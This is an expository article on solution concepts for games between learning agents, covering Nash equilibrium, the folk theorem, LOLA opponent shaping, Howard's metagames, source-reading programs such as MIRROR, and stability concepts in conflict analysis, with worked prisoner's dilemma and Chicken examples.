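# Solution concepts for games between learning-aware agents

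## What a solution concept must do when players learn

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several players each choose a strategy and receive a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. A solution concept is a rule that selects, for every game in a class, the outcomes or behaviours counted as stable or expected. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, which economists have long treated as the default prediction of what will happen in a game. It is defined by comparing fixed strategies. But many real players, including people, firms and computer programs, adjust their behaviour as they play, and some take into account how the others are adjusting theirs. When a strategy is itself a learning process, it is not obvious whether the actions or the learning should be in equilibrium.

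### Nash equilibrium and a shared example

The definition of an equilibrium point comes from a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). Each player has a finite set of pure strategies and can also use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over the pure ones. A list of strategies, one for each player, "counters" another list if each strategy in it gives its player the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies in the second list. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself, which means that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium point. The proof applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, using the facts that the lists countering a given list form a convex set and that the mapping from lists to their counters has a closed graph.

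The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game with an unattractive equilibrium. In the version below, each player cooperates (C) or defects (D), and each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his 1984 book on tournaments between computer programs, and they have since become common, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. If Column cooperates, Row earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating; if Column defects, Row earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection (DD) is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation (CC). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who first discussed the puzzle at the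 RAND Corporation in 1950, seem to have valued it as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

### Repetition and the folk theorem

Suppose two players repeatedly play the same game, called the stage game, and remember what happened. A strategy for the repeated game specifies an action after every possible history. Players value a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures their patience.

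If both players follow the plan "cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever", a player who defects first gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted average of 5(1 − γ) + γ, or 5 − 4γ. Continuing to cooperate yields 3, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game whenever γ is at least 1/2. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, for every γ.

Many more outcomes are possible in equilibrium. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out the general result, which game theorists knew long before anyone published it. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it replies as well as it can, which is 1 in the shared dilemma. A payoff pair is feasible if some mixture of the four cells produces it on average, and individually rational if it gives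 both players more than their minimax payoffs. According to the folk theorem, every feasible and individually rational pair is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players discount the future little enough. The proof generalises the plan above by having the players follow a sequence of actions that yields the chosen pair. If one of them deviates, the other holds it to its minimax payoff forever.

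Two examples from the shared dilemma illustrate how much this allows. The players could take turns exploiting each other, averaging about 2.5 each. This requires γ of only 1/4, less patience than mutual cooperation does. They could also alternate between CC and a round in which Row defects while Column cooperates. A patient Row then averages about 4 and Column about 1.5. Column accepts this once γ reaches roughly 0.84, because the threatened alternative is 1.

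A threat to punish is credible only if the punisher would not lose by carrying it out. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version of the folk theorem for all two-player games in which carrying out the punishment is in the punisher's interest. Credibility is hardly a problem in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the stage game. The open horizon matters more. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With an open horizon, repetition explains how cooperation can be stable, but it also makes almost every other outcome stable.

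### Learning rules as strategies

A strategy in a repeated game fixes an action after every history, and Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) point out in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that most such strategies embody some kind of learning rule. Fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, counts the opponent's past actions, treats their frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy and plays a best reply to it. In general, a learning rule maps what a player has observed so far to its next action or next parameters. An equilibrium between learning rules is therefore formally a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game, and the folk theorem applies to it in full unless something further restricts the rules.

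Shoham and colleagues also use a small game to distinguish learning from what they call teaching. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. The payoffs for Up are (1, 0) against Left and (3, 2) against Right; those for Down are (2, 1) and (4, 0). Down is better for Row whatever Column does. But if Row keeps playing Down, an attentive Column learns to answer with Left, and Row gets 2. If Row keeps playing Up instead, Column learns to answer with Right, and Row gets 3. Row will never discover this if it takes Column's behaviour as given.

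That is the difference between a naive learner, which improves its own payoff while treating the other players as fixed, and a learning-aware agent, whose choices take account of how the others will learn from them. Machine learning researchers write both as updates of parameters. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two players' policies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma a policy might consist of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the round before. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be player 1's expected discounted payoff when those policies meet, and V₂ the same for player 2. The policies stay fixed through a whole run of the game, and learning happens between runs. The naive learner climbs its own payoff gradient:

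θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ stands for the derivatives with respect to θ₁, and δ is the step size. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learner, LOLA for short, that looks one step ahead. It supposes that player 2 is naive and is about to move by Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where η is the step size it attributes to player 2. It then tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after that move. For a small Δθ₂ this is approximately

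V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

where the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. Player 2's step depends on θ₁, because player 2's incentives depend on how player 1 plays. Differentiating through that step gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term in the sum is the naive one. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how player 1's payoff responds to changes in player 2's parameters, and the matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 2's own gradient shifts when player 1 changes θ₁. Their product points towards policies that give player 2 a reason to move in player 1's favour. This is opponent shaping, which means acting to steer another player's learning to one's own benefit.

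The shared dilemma shows what the shaping term does. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability q in every round, while player 1 cooperates with probability x after player 2 has cooperated and y after player 2 has defected. Payoffs are long-run averages, and all three probabilities start at 1/2. Player 1's naive gradient is −0.75 in both x and y, so a naive learner cooperates less in both cases. The shaping term adds 10.5η to the x gradient and subtracts 14η from the y gradient. Once η exceeds 1/14, player 1 cooperates more after cooperation and less after defection. This moves it towards tit-for-tat, the strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's last move. If player 1 could not condition on the past, the same term would push it further into defection, because in the single-round game a more cooperative player 1 only makes defection more profitable for player 2.

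Foerster and colleagues left out the part of the full derivative that corrects player 1's own gradient for where player 2 is about to move, but is not meant to influence that move. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, calls this part "anticipate" to distinguish it from "shape". Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, kept this term and showed that LOLA's shaping term can push players away from points where every naive gradient is zero.

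LOLA's assumption about the opponent is also odd. *COLA* (2022) calls η the look-ahead rate and points out that it need not match the opponent's real learning rate, and that LOLA is inconsistent whenever the opponent is not naive. When two LOLA learners play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. A learner could instead assume that its opponent uses LOLA, but the opponent might assume the same, and so on without a natural end. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoid this regress by treating the learning itself as a game. Each round is a full run of the original game, the state is all players' current policies, and a move is the choice of one's next policy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) still draws this distinction, between methods that build the opponent's update into their own and methods that learn from experience how their actions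 change it.

### Three meanings of "equilibrium"

Writers on learning in games use the word "equilibrium" for at least three things, sometimes within one paper. Foerster and colleagues use it for two of them. They report that LOLA learners converge to the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, which is a fact about how the learners play. They also suggest that both players using LOLA may be a stable equilibrium, which is a claim about the choice of learning rule.

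In one sense, an outcome is stable if the replies players expect deter them from leaving it. In the shared dilemma, mutual cooperation (CC) gives Row 3. Row could get 5 by defecting, but Column would then get 0 and would presumably defect too, to get 1. That would leave Row with 1, so a Row who foresees this keeps cooperating. Column's reply is a sanction, meaning a reply that leaves the deviator no better off than before it deviated. CC is stable in this sense although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The weakness of this definition is that whether an outcome counts as stable depends on which replies the players find believable and how many moves ahead they look.

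A pair of learning rules can also be in equilibrium, when each is a best reply to the other. This criterion applies to the whole procedure, including what it would do against opponents it never meets. Shoham and colleagues describe this as a legitimate research programme that few had taken up. They ask, for example, whether fictitious play and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, could be in equilibrium with each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues made a rough comparison of this type, with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Against a naive learner, LOLA earned −1.28 a round and naive learning −1.99; against a LOLA learner, the figures were −1.04 and −1.54. LOLA was the better reply in both cases, but a best reply must do at least as well as every available rule, and they tried only a handful.

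Finally, "equilibrium" can mean a state or set of states where the learning process settles, whether or not anyone would choose it. When two naive learners play the single-round dilemma with probabilities p and q of cooperating, Row's expected payoff is 1 − p + 4q − pq. Its slope in p is −(1 + q), which is always negative, so p falls to zero. So does Column's q, and the process settles at DD. This is also the Nash equilibrium, but learning does not always settle at one. Letcher and colleagues give a game in which one player controls x and has loss xy, and the other controls y and has loss −xy. The origin is the only Nash equilibrium. With learning rate α, each round of naive learning multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α², so learners who start anywhere else spiral outwards.

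### Four tests

A solution concept for learning players can fail in several ways. The Nash equilibrium is a useful benchmark because its strengths and weaknesses are well known.

The first requirement is existence, meaning that the concept should select at least one outcome in every game of its class. Nash's theorem guarantees this for all finite games, which is a large part of Nash equilibrium's appeal. But a rule that selected every outcome would meet this requirement too, so a concept should also narrow the outcomes down. Nash observed that outside two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, different equilibria can give the players different payoffs. The folk theorem shows how serious this problem is in repeated games. Equilibria of the same dilemma can give payoffs of (3, 3), (1, 1) or (4, 1.5), so the concept predicts very little about how the game will turn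 out.

Learning rules and solution concepts also differ in how much players must know. A player needs only its own payoffs to see that defection is better in a single round of the dilemma. The naive update likewise contains V₁ but not V₂. LOLA's update contains V₂ and θ₂, so the learner must know or estimate its opponent's payoffs and policy. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the policy from observed actions and found the results less reliable. Equilibria of repeated games require players to know even more. Shoham and colleagues stress that the strategy space is immense and doubt that players survey it. As an example, they say that equilibrium players never win the rock-paper-scissors championships, even though equilibrium play there only requires choosing at random.

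The last test is whether actual learning reaches the selected outcomes. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that, after seven decades of search, nobody has found a learning process that is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game and whose steps are feasible to compute. This matters because defenders of the Nash equilibrium have often answered its other difficulties by saying that players will eventually reach one. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) had argued that for some games no learning process can guarantee convergence, even if its steps need not be feasible to compute. Biggar and colleagues reply that this proof depends on special coincidences in the payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence, and they conjecture that the real obstacle is the difficulty of computing each step.

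Researchers disagree about how much a failure on this test should count. Shoham and colleagues ask whether anyone should be disturbed when learners do not converge to equilibrium play, and suggest that the learners' payoffs may matter more. Biggar and colleagues would instead replace the Nash equilibrium with a description of where a specified learning process ends up. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Someone designing a learner to earn high payoffs can ignore non-convergence. It does matter when a solution concept is used to predict what learners will do, because an outcome that learning never reaches is a wrong prediction, even if it would be stable once players were there.

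## Howard's metagames and the equilibria of conditional policies

Mutual cooperation in the shared dilemma looks stable if each player expects the other to answer a defection with a defection. A theory built on that idea has to explain where the expected replies come from. Nigel Howard, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as probably the first to study conditional strategies systematically, made these replies part of the game. In *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), his players choose policies that specify an action for each thing the others might do, and he looks for Nash equilibria among these policies.

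### The construction

Let G be a finite game and k one of its players. In the metagame kG, player k chooses a function that assigns one of k's strategies in G to every combination of the other players' strategies. The other players have the same strategies as in G. Their choices determine k's strategy through the function, and the payoffs are those of G for the resulting combination. So kG is the game that would exist if k could choose a strategy in G knowing the others' choices.

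Since kG is also a game, the same step applies to it. In jkG, player j chooses a function whose inputs are the others' strategies in kG, including k's functions. An outcome of G is a metaequilibrium if some equilibrium of one of these metagames produces it.

Suppose Column is the first player in the shared dilemma to get conditional policies. Column can always cooperate, always defect, match Row's action, or do the opposite, while Row still just cooperates or defects. This game has one equilibrium, in which Row defects and Column always defects, so one level of conditional policies still leads to mutual defection. If Column matches, Row prefers to cooperate because it gets 3 instead of 1. But once Row cooperates, Column gains by switching from matching to always defecting, because it gets 5 instead of 3.

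### Sixty-four cells

At the next level, Row's action can depend on Column's policy. A Row policy specifies an action for each of Column's four policies, so Row has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the metagame has 16 × 4 = 64 cells. In the table, the four letters of a Row policy are its actions against always cooperate, always defect, match and oppose, in that order. Row's payoff comes first, and the equilibria are in bold.

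| Row's policy | Column always cooperates | Column always defects | Column matches | Column opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCCC | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| CCCD | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| CCDC | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| CCDD | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| CDCC | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| CDCD | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | **3, 3** | 5, 0 |
| CDDC | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| CDDD | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
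| DCCC | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| DCCD | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| DCDC | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| DCDD | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| DDCC | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| DDCD | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | **3, 3** | 5, 0 |
| DDDC | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| DDDD | 5, 0 | **1, 1** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Row's best response is to cooperate if Column matches and to defect against Column's other three policies, which rules out half the cells. In 16 of the remaining 32, Column either opposes Row's move or always cooperates, and gets 0, although it could secure at least 1 by always defecting. The other 16 are the cells where Column always defects and Row defects, and those where Column matches and Row cooperates.

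If Column always defects, it gets 1. If Row cooperated against any other policy, Column could get 3 or 5 by switching to it, so Row's policy has to be DDDD. If Column matches, it gets 3. Row must then defect against always defect and against oppose, because Column could otherwise get 5 by switching to one of them. Row can either cooperate or defect against an unconditional cooperator, since Column would get at most 3 by switching to that policy. So exactly three cells are equilibria: DDDD with always defect, which ends in mutual defection (DD), and CDCD or DDCD with match, which both end in mutual cooperation (CC). *The Cybernetics of nonzero sum games* (Bell, 1972) found the same three with different payoffs, because only the ranking of the outcomes matters here.

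Philosophers later proposed both cooperative Row policies as principles of rational choice. CDCD cooperates with anyone who would cooperate in return, and corresponds to David Gauthier's constrained maximisation. DDCD, which is Peter Danielson's reciprocal cooperation, cooperates only with a player who would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. It earns 5 against an unconditional cooperator, while CDCD earns 3.

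DDCD is also Row's best reply to every policy Column could choose, so Row can adopt it without guessing Column's policy. A Column that works this out will match, because matching gets it 3 and its other policies get it 0 or 1. These two steps of reasoning lead to CC rather than DD, provided both players know who is Row. Bell objects that this makes a symmetric game lopsided, and would rather be Row. If Column matches, Row gets at least 1 even if it makes a mistake, whereas a Column facing DDCD gets 0 if it mistakenly always cooperates.

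### Which outcomes can be metaequilibria

Howard's characterisation theorem makes it unnecessary to write out such tables. Ille (2013), in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, gives a version with three tests. An outcome is rational for a player if the player cannot improve on it by changing strategy alone. It is symmetric metarational if the others have one joint strategy that would leave the player no better off, whatever the player switched to. It is general metarational if, for each switch, the others have some reply that would leave the player no better off, where the reply may differ from switch to switch. An outcome that passes one test also passes the ones after it. (Conflict analysis later moved these tests to graphs of possible moves.)

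With two players and only pure strategies, the two metarational tests reduce to payoff thresholds. A player's guarantee is the highest payoff it can secure with a single action, whatever the other player does. The guarantee is never higher than the minimax payoff to which the other player can hold it, and may be lower. An outcome is an equilibrium of the 64-cell metagame, where Row reacts to Column's policies, exactly when it gives Row at least its guarantee and Column at least its minimax payoff.

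The thresholds differ because the players can punish in different ways. Column's policy can answer each of Row's actions with the reply that hurts Row most. Row answers a change in Column's policy with a single action, and the new policy then replies to it, so Row needs an action that hurts Column whatever the reply. In the shared dilemma all four thresholds are 1. CC and DD meet the threshold for both players, but the outcomes with a lone defector fall short because the cooperator gets 0.

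The third level adds no new equilibrium outcomes, although it gives Column more than four billion ways to choose a policy in response to Row's. Row's hardest policy to punish is the one that always gives the best reply, which is DDCD in the dilemma. Even against DDCD, Column can choose a policy that answers every action with the most damaging reply, and this holds Row to its guarantee, as at the second level. Row's means of punishing Column are unchanged. Howard proved, as Bell reports, that once the construction has named every player, naming any of them again never adds new equilibrium outcomes.

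Every finite two-player game has a metaequilibrium, though some have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. One arises when Row takes an action that secures its guarantee and Column gives its best reply, since Column then gets at least its minimax payoff. The order of construction can matter a great deal. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and Row wins if the coins match while Column wins if they differ. If Row reacts to Column's policies, Column wins in every equilibrium, because its policy responds to Row's actual coin. In the other order, Row wins in every equilibrium. Bell describes the solution as the set of equilibrium outcomes common to both orders, which keeps CC and DD in the prisoner's dilemma but leaves no outcome in matching pennies.

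### The dispute over the dilemma

R. J. Harris objected early on that conditional policies change the game, because the prisoners in the original story can only confess or stay silent. Anatol Rapoport, who had publicised Howard's solution, replied that any referee has to translate strategies into actions, so the referee's job is the same in the metagame. Bell sides with Harris and imagines a district attorney asking a prisoner whether he confesses. The prisoner answers that he does, unless the other prisoner says he will confess if and only if the first one does. The district attorney seems unlikely to accept this answer.

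Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, accepted the metagame for the sake of argument and claimed that the dilemma comes back anyway. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One player has convinced the other to cooperate, by metagame reasoning or by other means.
2. The first player can now do better by defecting, which pays 5 instead of 3.
3. Each player needs to optimise, so each faces a further choice between cooperating and exploiting the other's cooperation.
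4. This further game has the same structure as the original dilemma, so mutual defection is again its equilibrium.

The second step is false in the 64-cell game, because if Column switches from matching to always defecting, Row's policy is to defect in return. The step becomes true if Column can present itself as a matcher, wait until Row has cooperated, and then defect. The metagame doesn't allow this, but it is possible for two people choosing in separate prison cells, because neither can react to what the other does.

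This objection applies more to Column's cooperative policy than to Row's. Row's DDCD prescribes the best action against each Column policy, so Row never has a reason to abandon it. Column's promise to match is less credible, because keeping it lowers Column's payoff by 2 once Row has cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why either player should expect the other to carry out an intention if there is a benefit in ignoring it. In the dilemma, that question applies to Column. Nigel Howard's analysis of the Vietnam War had a related difficulty. Restraint required one side to adopt tit-for-tat and the other to refrain from escalating against tit-for-tat but escalate against other policies. Howard said both policies had to be credible but left open which side should adopt which, and Bell suspects that negotiators might see this choice as the main issue.

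Ille discusses a similar charge under the name "metagame fallacy". The supposed mistake is to assume that rational players must behave alike, when a player convinced that the other will cooperate can still gain by defecting. This criticism of the 64-cell game seems misdirected, since Row and Column hold quite different policies at its cooperative equilibria. It better fits an earlier argument by Rapoport. According to J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), Rapoport suggested in 1966 that two rational players in the same position will necessarily reach the same decision, so each should pick the better of CC and DD. Rapoport did not press the point and later supported the metagame solution instead.

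Nigel Howard answered in *Prisoner's Dilemma: The Solution by General Metagames* (1976) that his solution is descriptive, not normative, and consists of showing that cooperation is an equilibrium of the full metagame. A prisoner deciding whether to confess therefore learns only that mutual cooperation and mutual confession can both be stable. A descriptive theory also has to fit the evidence, and the evidence for metagame theory was thin. Bell, writing in 1972, saw no clear evidence that it described anything, although Howard had reported experiments of his own. Bell's survey of repeated dilemma experiments also found that the share of cooperative choices varied consistently with the sizes of the payoffs. Metagame theory cannot explain this variation because it uses only the ranking of outcomes.

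Ille defends cooperation on other grounds, by assuming that each player believes the other will make the same choice with probability p. In the shared dilemma, cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so cooperation is better if p exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. Robinson's second step fails under this assumption because a player who considers defecting no longer treats the other's cooperation as given.

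This defence makes a strong assumption about beliefs. Each player must treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, which is a disputed way of reasoning. Ille says that mutual cooperation also requires common knowledge of the players' ability to anticipate each other, calls this very restrictive, and falls back on the point that real interactions are seldom played only once. The defence also largely replaces Howard's theory. DD is always an equilibrium in the metagame, but here it stops being one once p is above 5/7, because each player then strictly prefers to cooperate. The threshold also depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which don't matter in the metagame.

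### Programs that read each other

J. V. Howard, who is not the Howard who invented metagames, avoided the question of what rational people would do by replacing them with computer programs. Each program receives the text of its opponent before they play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The programs can't both follow the obvious plan of simulating the opponent before deciding, because each simulation would contain another simulation and neither program would ever finish.

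J. V. Howard's MIRROR program does not predict its opponent. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. To avoid containing an endless series of copies of itself, the program consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks whether the opponent's text is the quoted passage followed by that passage in quotation marks. J. V. Howard wrote a working version in BASIC. In a tournament with the payoffs of the shared dilemma, where five MIRROR programs and five unconditional defectors each meet every other program once, each MIRROR would earn 17 points and each defector 9.

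Two MIRROR programs are in equilibrium, because replacing one of them with any other text makes its opponent defect. Robinson's second step is impossible here, because the program is the player and contains no line that would let it defect after its opponent has recognised it. But MIRROR is very brittle. If someone copies the program and adds a few spaces, the copy counts as a different type, and the two versions will defect against each other. J. V. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutines that handle the dilemma, which lets more programs cooperate but does not solve the problem of cooperating with well-meaning strangers.

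A program can also predict its opponent if it runs faster. J. V. Howard's TAT-FOR-TAT runs on a fast computer, works out what a slower opponent will do, and makes the same move. This is Column's matching policy, which J. V. Howard identifies as a first-level metagame strategy. The slow program gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does best to cooperate. An even faster program could predict TAT-FOR-TAT, and no program can predict all the others.

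The forum post *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* finds the same limitation in the whole hierarchy of policies. If one player's policy is exactly one level above the other's, the two resolve to a pair of actions. If the players are on the same level, one can try to resolve their policies starting from either side, and the answers may differ. A rule such as "go one level above the opponent" sends two identical players into a loop. Even in the dilemma, two players who both match could end up at CC or at DD, and a matcher facing an opposer has no consistent outcome.

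### From policies to learning rules

A learning rule also makes behaviour conditional on the other player, but its input is a record of past play, whereas a metagame policy responds to what the other player is choosing now, including how it would react to actions that nobody takes. A naive learner that cooperates less after being exploited has something like a conditional policy, but it responds late and only to what the opponent actually did.

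Inspection closes the gap if a player can read the other's policy, that policy is the one that will act, and the reading comes to an end. LOLA partly meets these conditions because it reads its opponent's parameters θ₂, and so adapts to the whole policy and not just to past actions. But θ₂ does not show how the opponent will update it, and two learners with identical parameters may update in opposite ways after the same defection. In a metagame between learning rules, each player would have to choose its rule based on the other's update procedure, and if both do this at once they face the same regress as J. V. Howard's simulators.

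Repetition can substitute for inspection if the players are patient enough. Tit-for-tat is the matching policy with a delay of one round. Against it, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0, ..., for a discounted average of 5/(1 + γ). Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternating once γ reaches 2/3, and at least as well as permanent defection once γ reaches 1/2. Learners usually take longer to respond. Suppose an opponent needs n rounds to notice that a player has begun to defect, and then defects for good. The defector averages 5 − 4γⁿ, so cooperation does at least as well only if γⁿ is at least 1/2. This requires γ to be at least about 0.933 for a delay of 10 rounds and 0.993 for 100 rounds. The metagame corresponds to a delay of zero, where a defector gets 1 from the start and patience is irrelevant.

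Past play also can't always distinguish one policy from another. As long as Row cooperates, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same record, so a learner in Row's position has to try defecting before it can follow DDCD, which treats the two differently. If Column plays tit-for-tat, defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns Row 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, a loss of one point before discounting. If Column defects forever after the first defection, Row can never get back to mutual cooperation, and the best it can do is defect as well, earning 1 in every later round instead of 3.

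## Metarational and sequential stability in conflict analysis

Howard's metagames quickly become very large, and Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel simplified the procedure from 1979 onwards. Their method, conflict analysis, keeps Howard's idea of a sanction but applies it directly to outcomes, by examining what could happen next if a player moved away from one. In 1987 Hipel, Marc Kilgour and Liping Fang turned the method into the graph model for conflict resolution, which includes several definitions of stability. These differ mainly in which replies a player should take into account.

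### Four kinds of stability

A graph model consists of decision makers, states, and each decision maker's moves and preferences over the states. Some moves are irreversible, such as a military attack. Preferences only rank states, and they don't have to be transitive, so a decision maker may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. In the prisoner's dilemma, the states are the four cells of the payoff table. Row moves between the rows, and Column moves between the columns.

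In conflict analysis, the players are already at some state, can see it, and can respond to each other's moves, unlike in a single round of the dilemma. As in the metagame, patience has no role, because only the state where the players end up matters.

Take a player i and a state s. An improvement is a move by i from s to a state that i strictly prefers. State s is

- Nash stable for i if i has no improvement;
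- general metarational (GMR) for i if, after each improvement, the others can move to a state that i does not prefer to s;
- symmetric metarational (SMR) for i if they can do this in such a way that i then has no single move to a state it prefers to s;
- sequentially stable (SEQ) for i if they can do this using only moves that are improvements for the players who make them.

A state is an equilibrium under one of these concepts if it is stable for every player. The two metarational concepts restate Howard's tests in terms of moves between states, and Fraser and Hipel added sequential stability. With three or more players, a sanction can consist of several moves by different opponents, but no opponent can move twice in a row.

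*Categorical Approach to Conflict Resolution* (Kato 2023, largely rewritten in 2026) proves that Nash stability implies both SMR and SEQ, and that each of these implies GMR. If i has no improvement from s, there is nothing to sanction, so the other three conditions hold trivially. SMR implies GMR because an SMR sanction is a GMR sanction with an extra property. SEQ implies GMR because a sequence of improvements is a sequence of moves.

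In the shared dilemma, if Row defects from mutual cooperation (CC), Column can sanction it by defecting too, which also improves Column's own payoff. Row cannot escape this sanction, because its only further move is back to cooperation, which gives it 0. CC is therefore an equilibrium under GMR, SMR and SEQ. Mutual defection (DD) is the Nash equilibrium and therefore an equilibrium under all four concepts. If Row cooperates alone, it can improve from 0 to 1 by defecting. Column's only reply would give Row 5, which is not a sanction, so the outcomes with a lone defector are unstable under every concept.

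### Must a sanction be credible?

Column's sanction is in its own interest in the dilemma but not in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. The numbers are ranks, with 4 the best.

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Row drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both players are swerving, Row gains by driving straight. Column can respond by driving straight too, which leaves Row with 1, and Row can then get no more than 2 by swerving again. So the outcome where both swerve is a GMR and SMR equilibrium. It is not sequentially stable, because Column would lower its own payoff from 2 to 1 by carrying out the sanction, and Row has little reason to be deterred if it knows this.

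SEQ is harder to apply because a player has to know everyone else's preferences, while checking GMR or SMR requires only its own. *Non-Cooperative Stability Definitions for Strategic Analysis of Generic Water Resources Conflicts* (Madani and Hipel, 2011) sets out this difference in a comparison of the concepts. GMR suits a very cautious player, or one who can't tell which threats are empty.

The 1995 talks that produced the DVD illustrate the difference. Sony and Philips's camp and Toshiba's camp had rival formats, and a working group of computer companies wanted a single one. Kato (2026), in *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, models the talks with 33 states. Under GMR, neither camp would launch its format alone at any stage, because the group could always refuse support or endorse the rival. Under SEQ, whether a camp would launch alone depends on what it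 believes the group would do. If Toshiba's camp believed the group favoured Toshiba's format, it had no credible sanction to fear. Kato reconstructed the preferences from public accounts and offers the case as an illustration, not an explanation of why the camps agreed.

SEQ's test of credibility is crude because it only checks whether each sanctioning move pays off immediately. Ille explains that this avoids cycles and prevents players from hurting themselves in the hope that later replies will make up for it. But a player might sensibly accept a short-term loss, and a move that pays off immediately might leave the player worse off after the next reply.

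Fraser and Hipel also allowed for players who switch strategies at the same time. In Chicken, both drivers are tempted to stop swerving, and if both do, they crash. Each may therefore keep swerving even though the other has no credible reply to a switch, and the outcome where both swerve counts as simultaneously stable. Ille calls this a weaker and rarer form of stability and says an analyst should check whether it is plausible in each case.

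### How many moves ahead?

Under Nash stability a player looks one move ahead, under GMR and SEQ two, and under SMR three. There is no obvious reason to stop at any of these, so limited-move stability makes the number of moves, h, a parameter. *Classifying Limited-Move Stability Cycles in 2 × 2 Games* (Rêgo, de Oliveira et al., 2025) defines it for two players by working backwards. Let G_h(i, s) be the state where player i expects play to end if it is i's turn at s and at most h moves remain, with G_0(i, s) = s. When moves remain, i considers each state t it could move to and the final state it would expect from there, G_{h−1}(j, t), where j is the other player. It moves only if it strictly prefers the best of these final states to s. If it stays, play ends at s. State s is stable for i at horizon h if G_h(i, s) = s. At h = 1 this is Nash stability.

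In the prisoner's dilemma, CC and DD are the equilibria at every horizon of two or more. Chicken has no equilibrium at horizon 2, and from horizon 3 onwards its only equilibrium is the outcome where both drivers swerve. If Row drives straight from there, Column does the same and accepts the crash, because it expects Row to swerve next. Column would then get 4 and Row 2, so Row is better off continuing to swerve. This sanction is irrational under SEQ, but it becomes credible when players look further ahead. The two Nash equilibria also stop being stable, since a driver who is swerving alone can force a crash and wait for the other to swerve.

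This conclusion depends heavily on the order of moves. Players alternate, and play ends when one stays put, so a driver who causes the crash can leave the other to get them out of it. If the other driver could wait just as long, the threat would no longer work.

Some games never settle down as the horizon grows. Rêgo and colleagues work through one with these rankings:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
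| Up | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |

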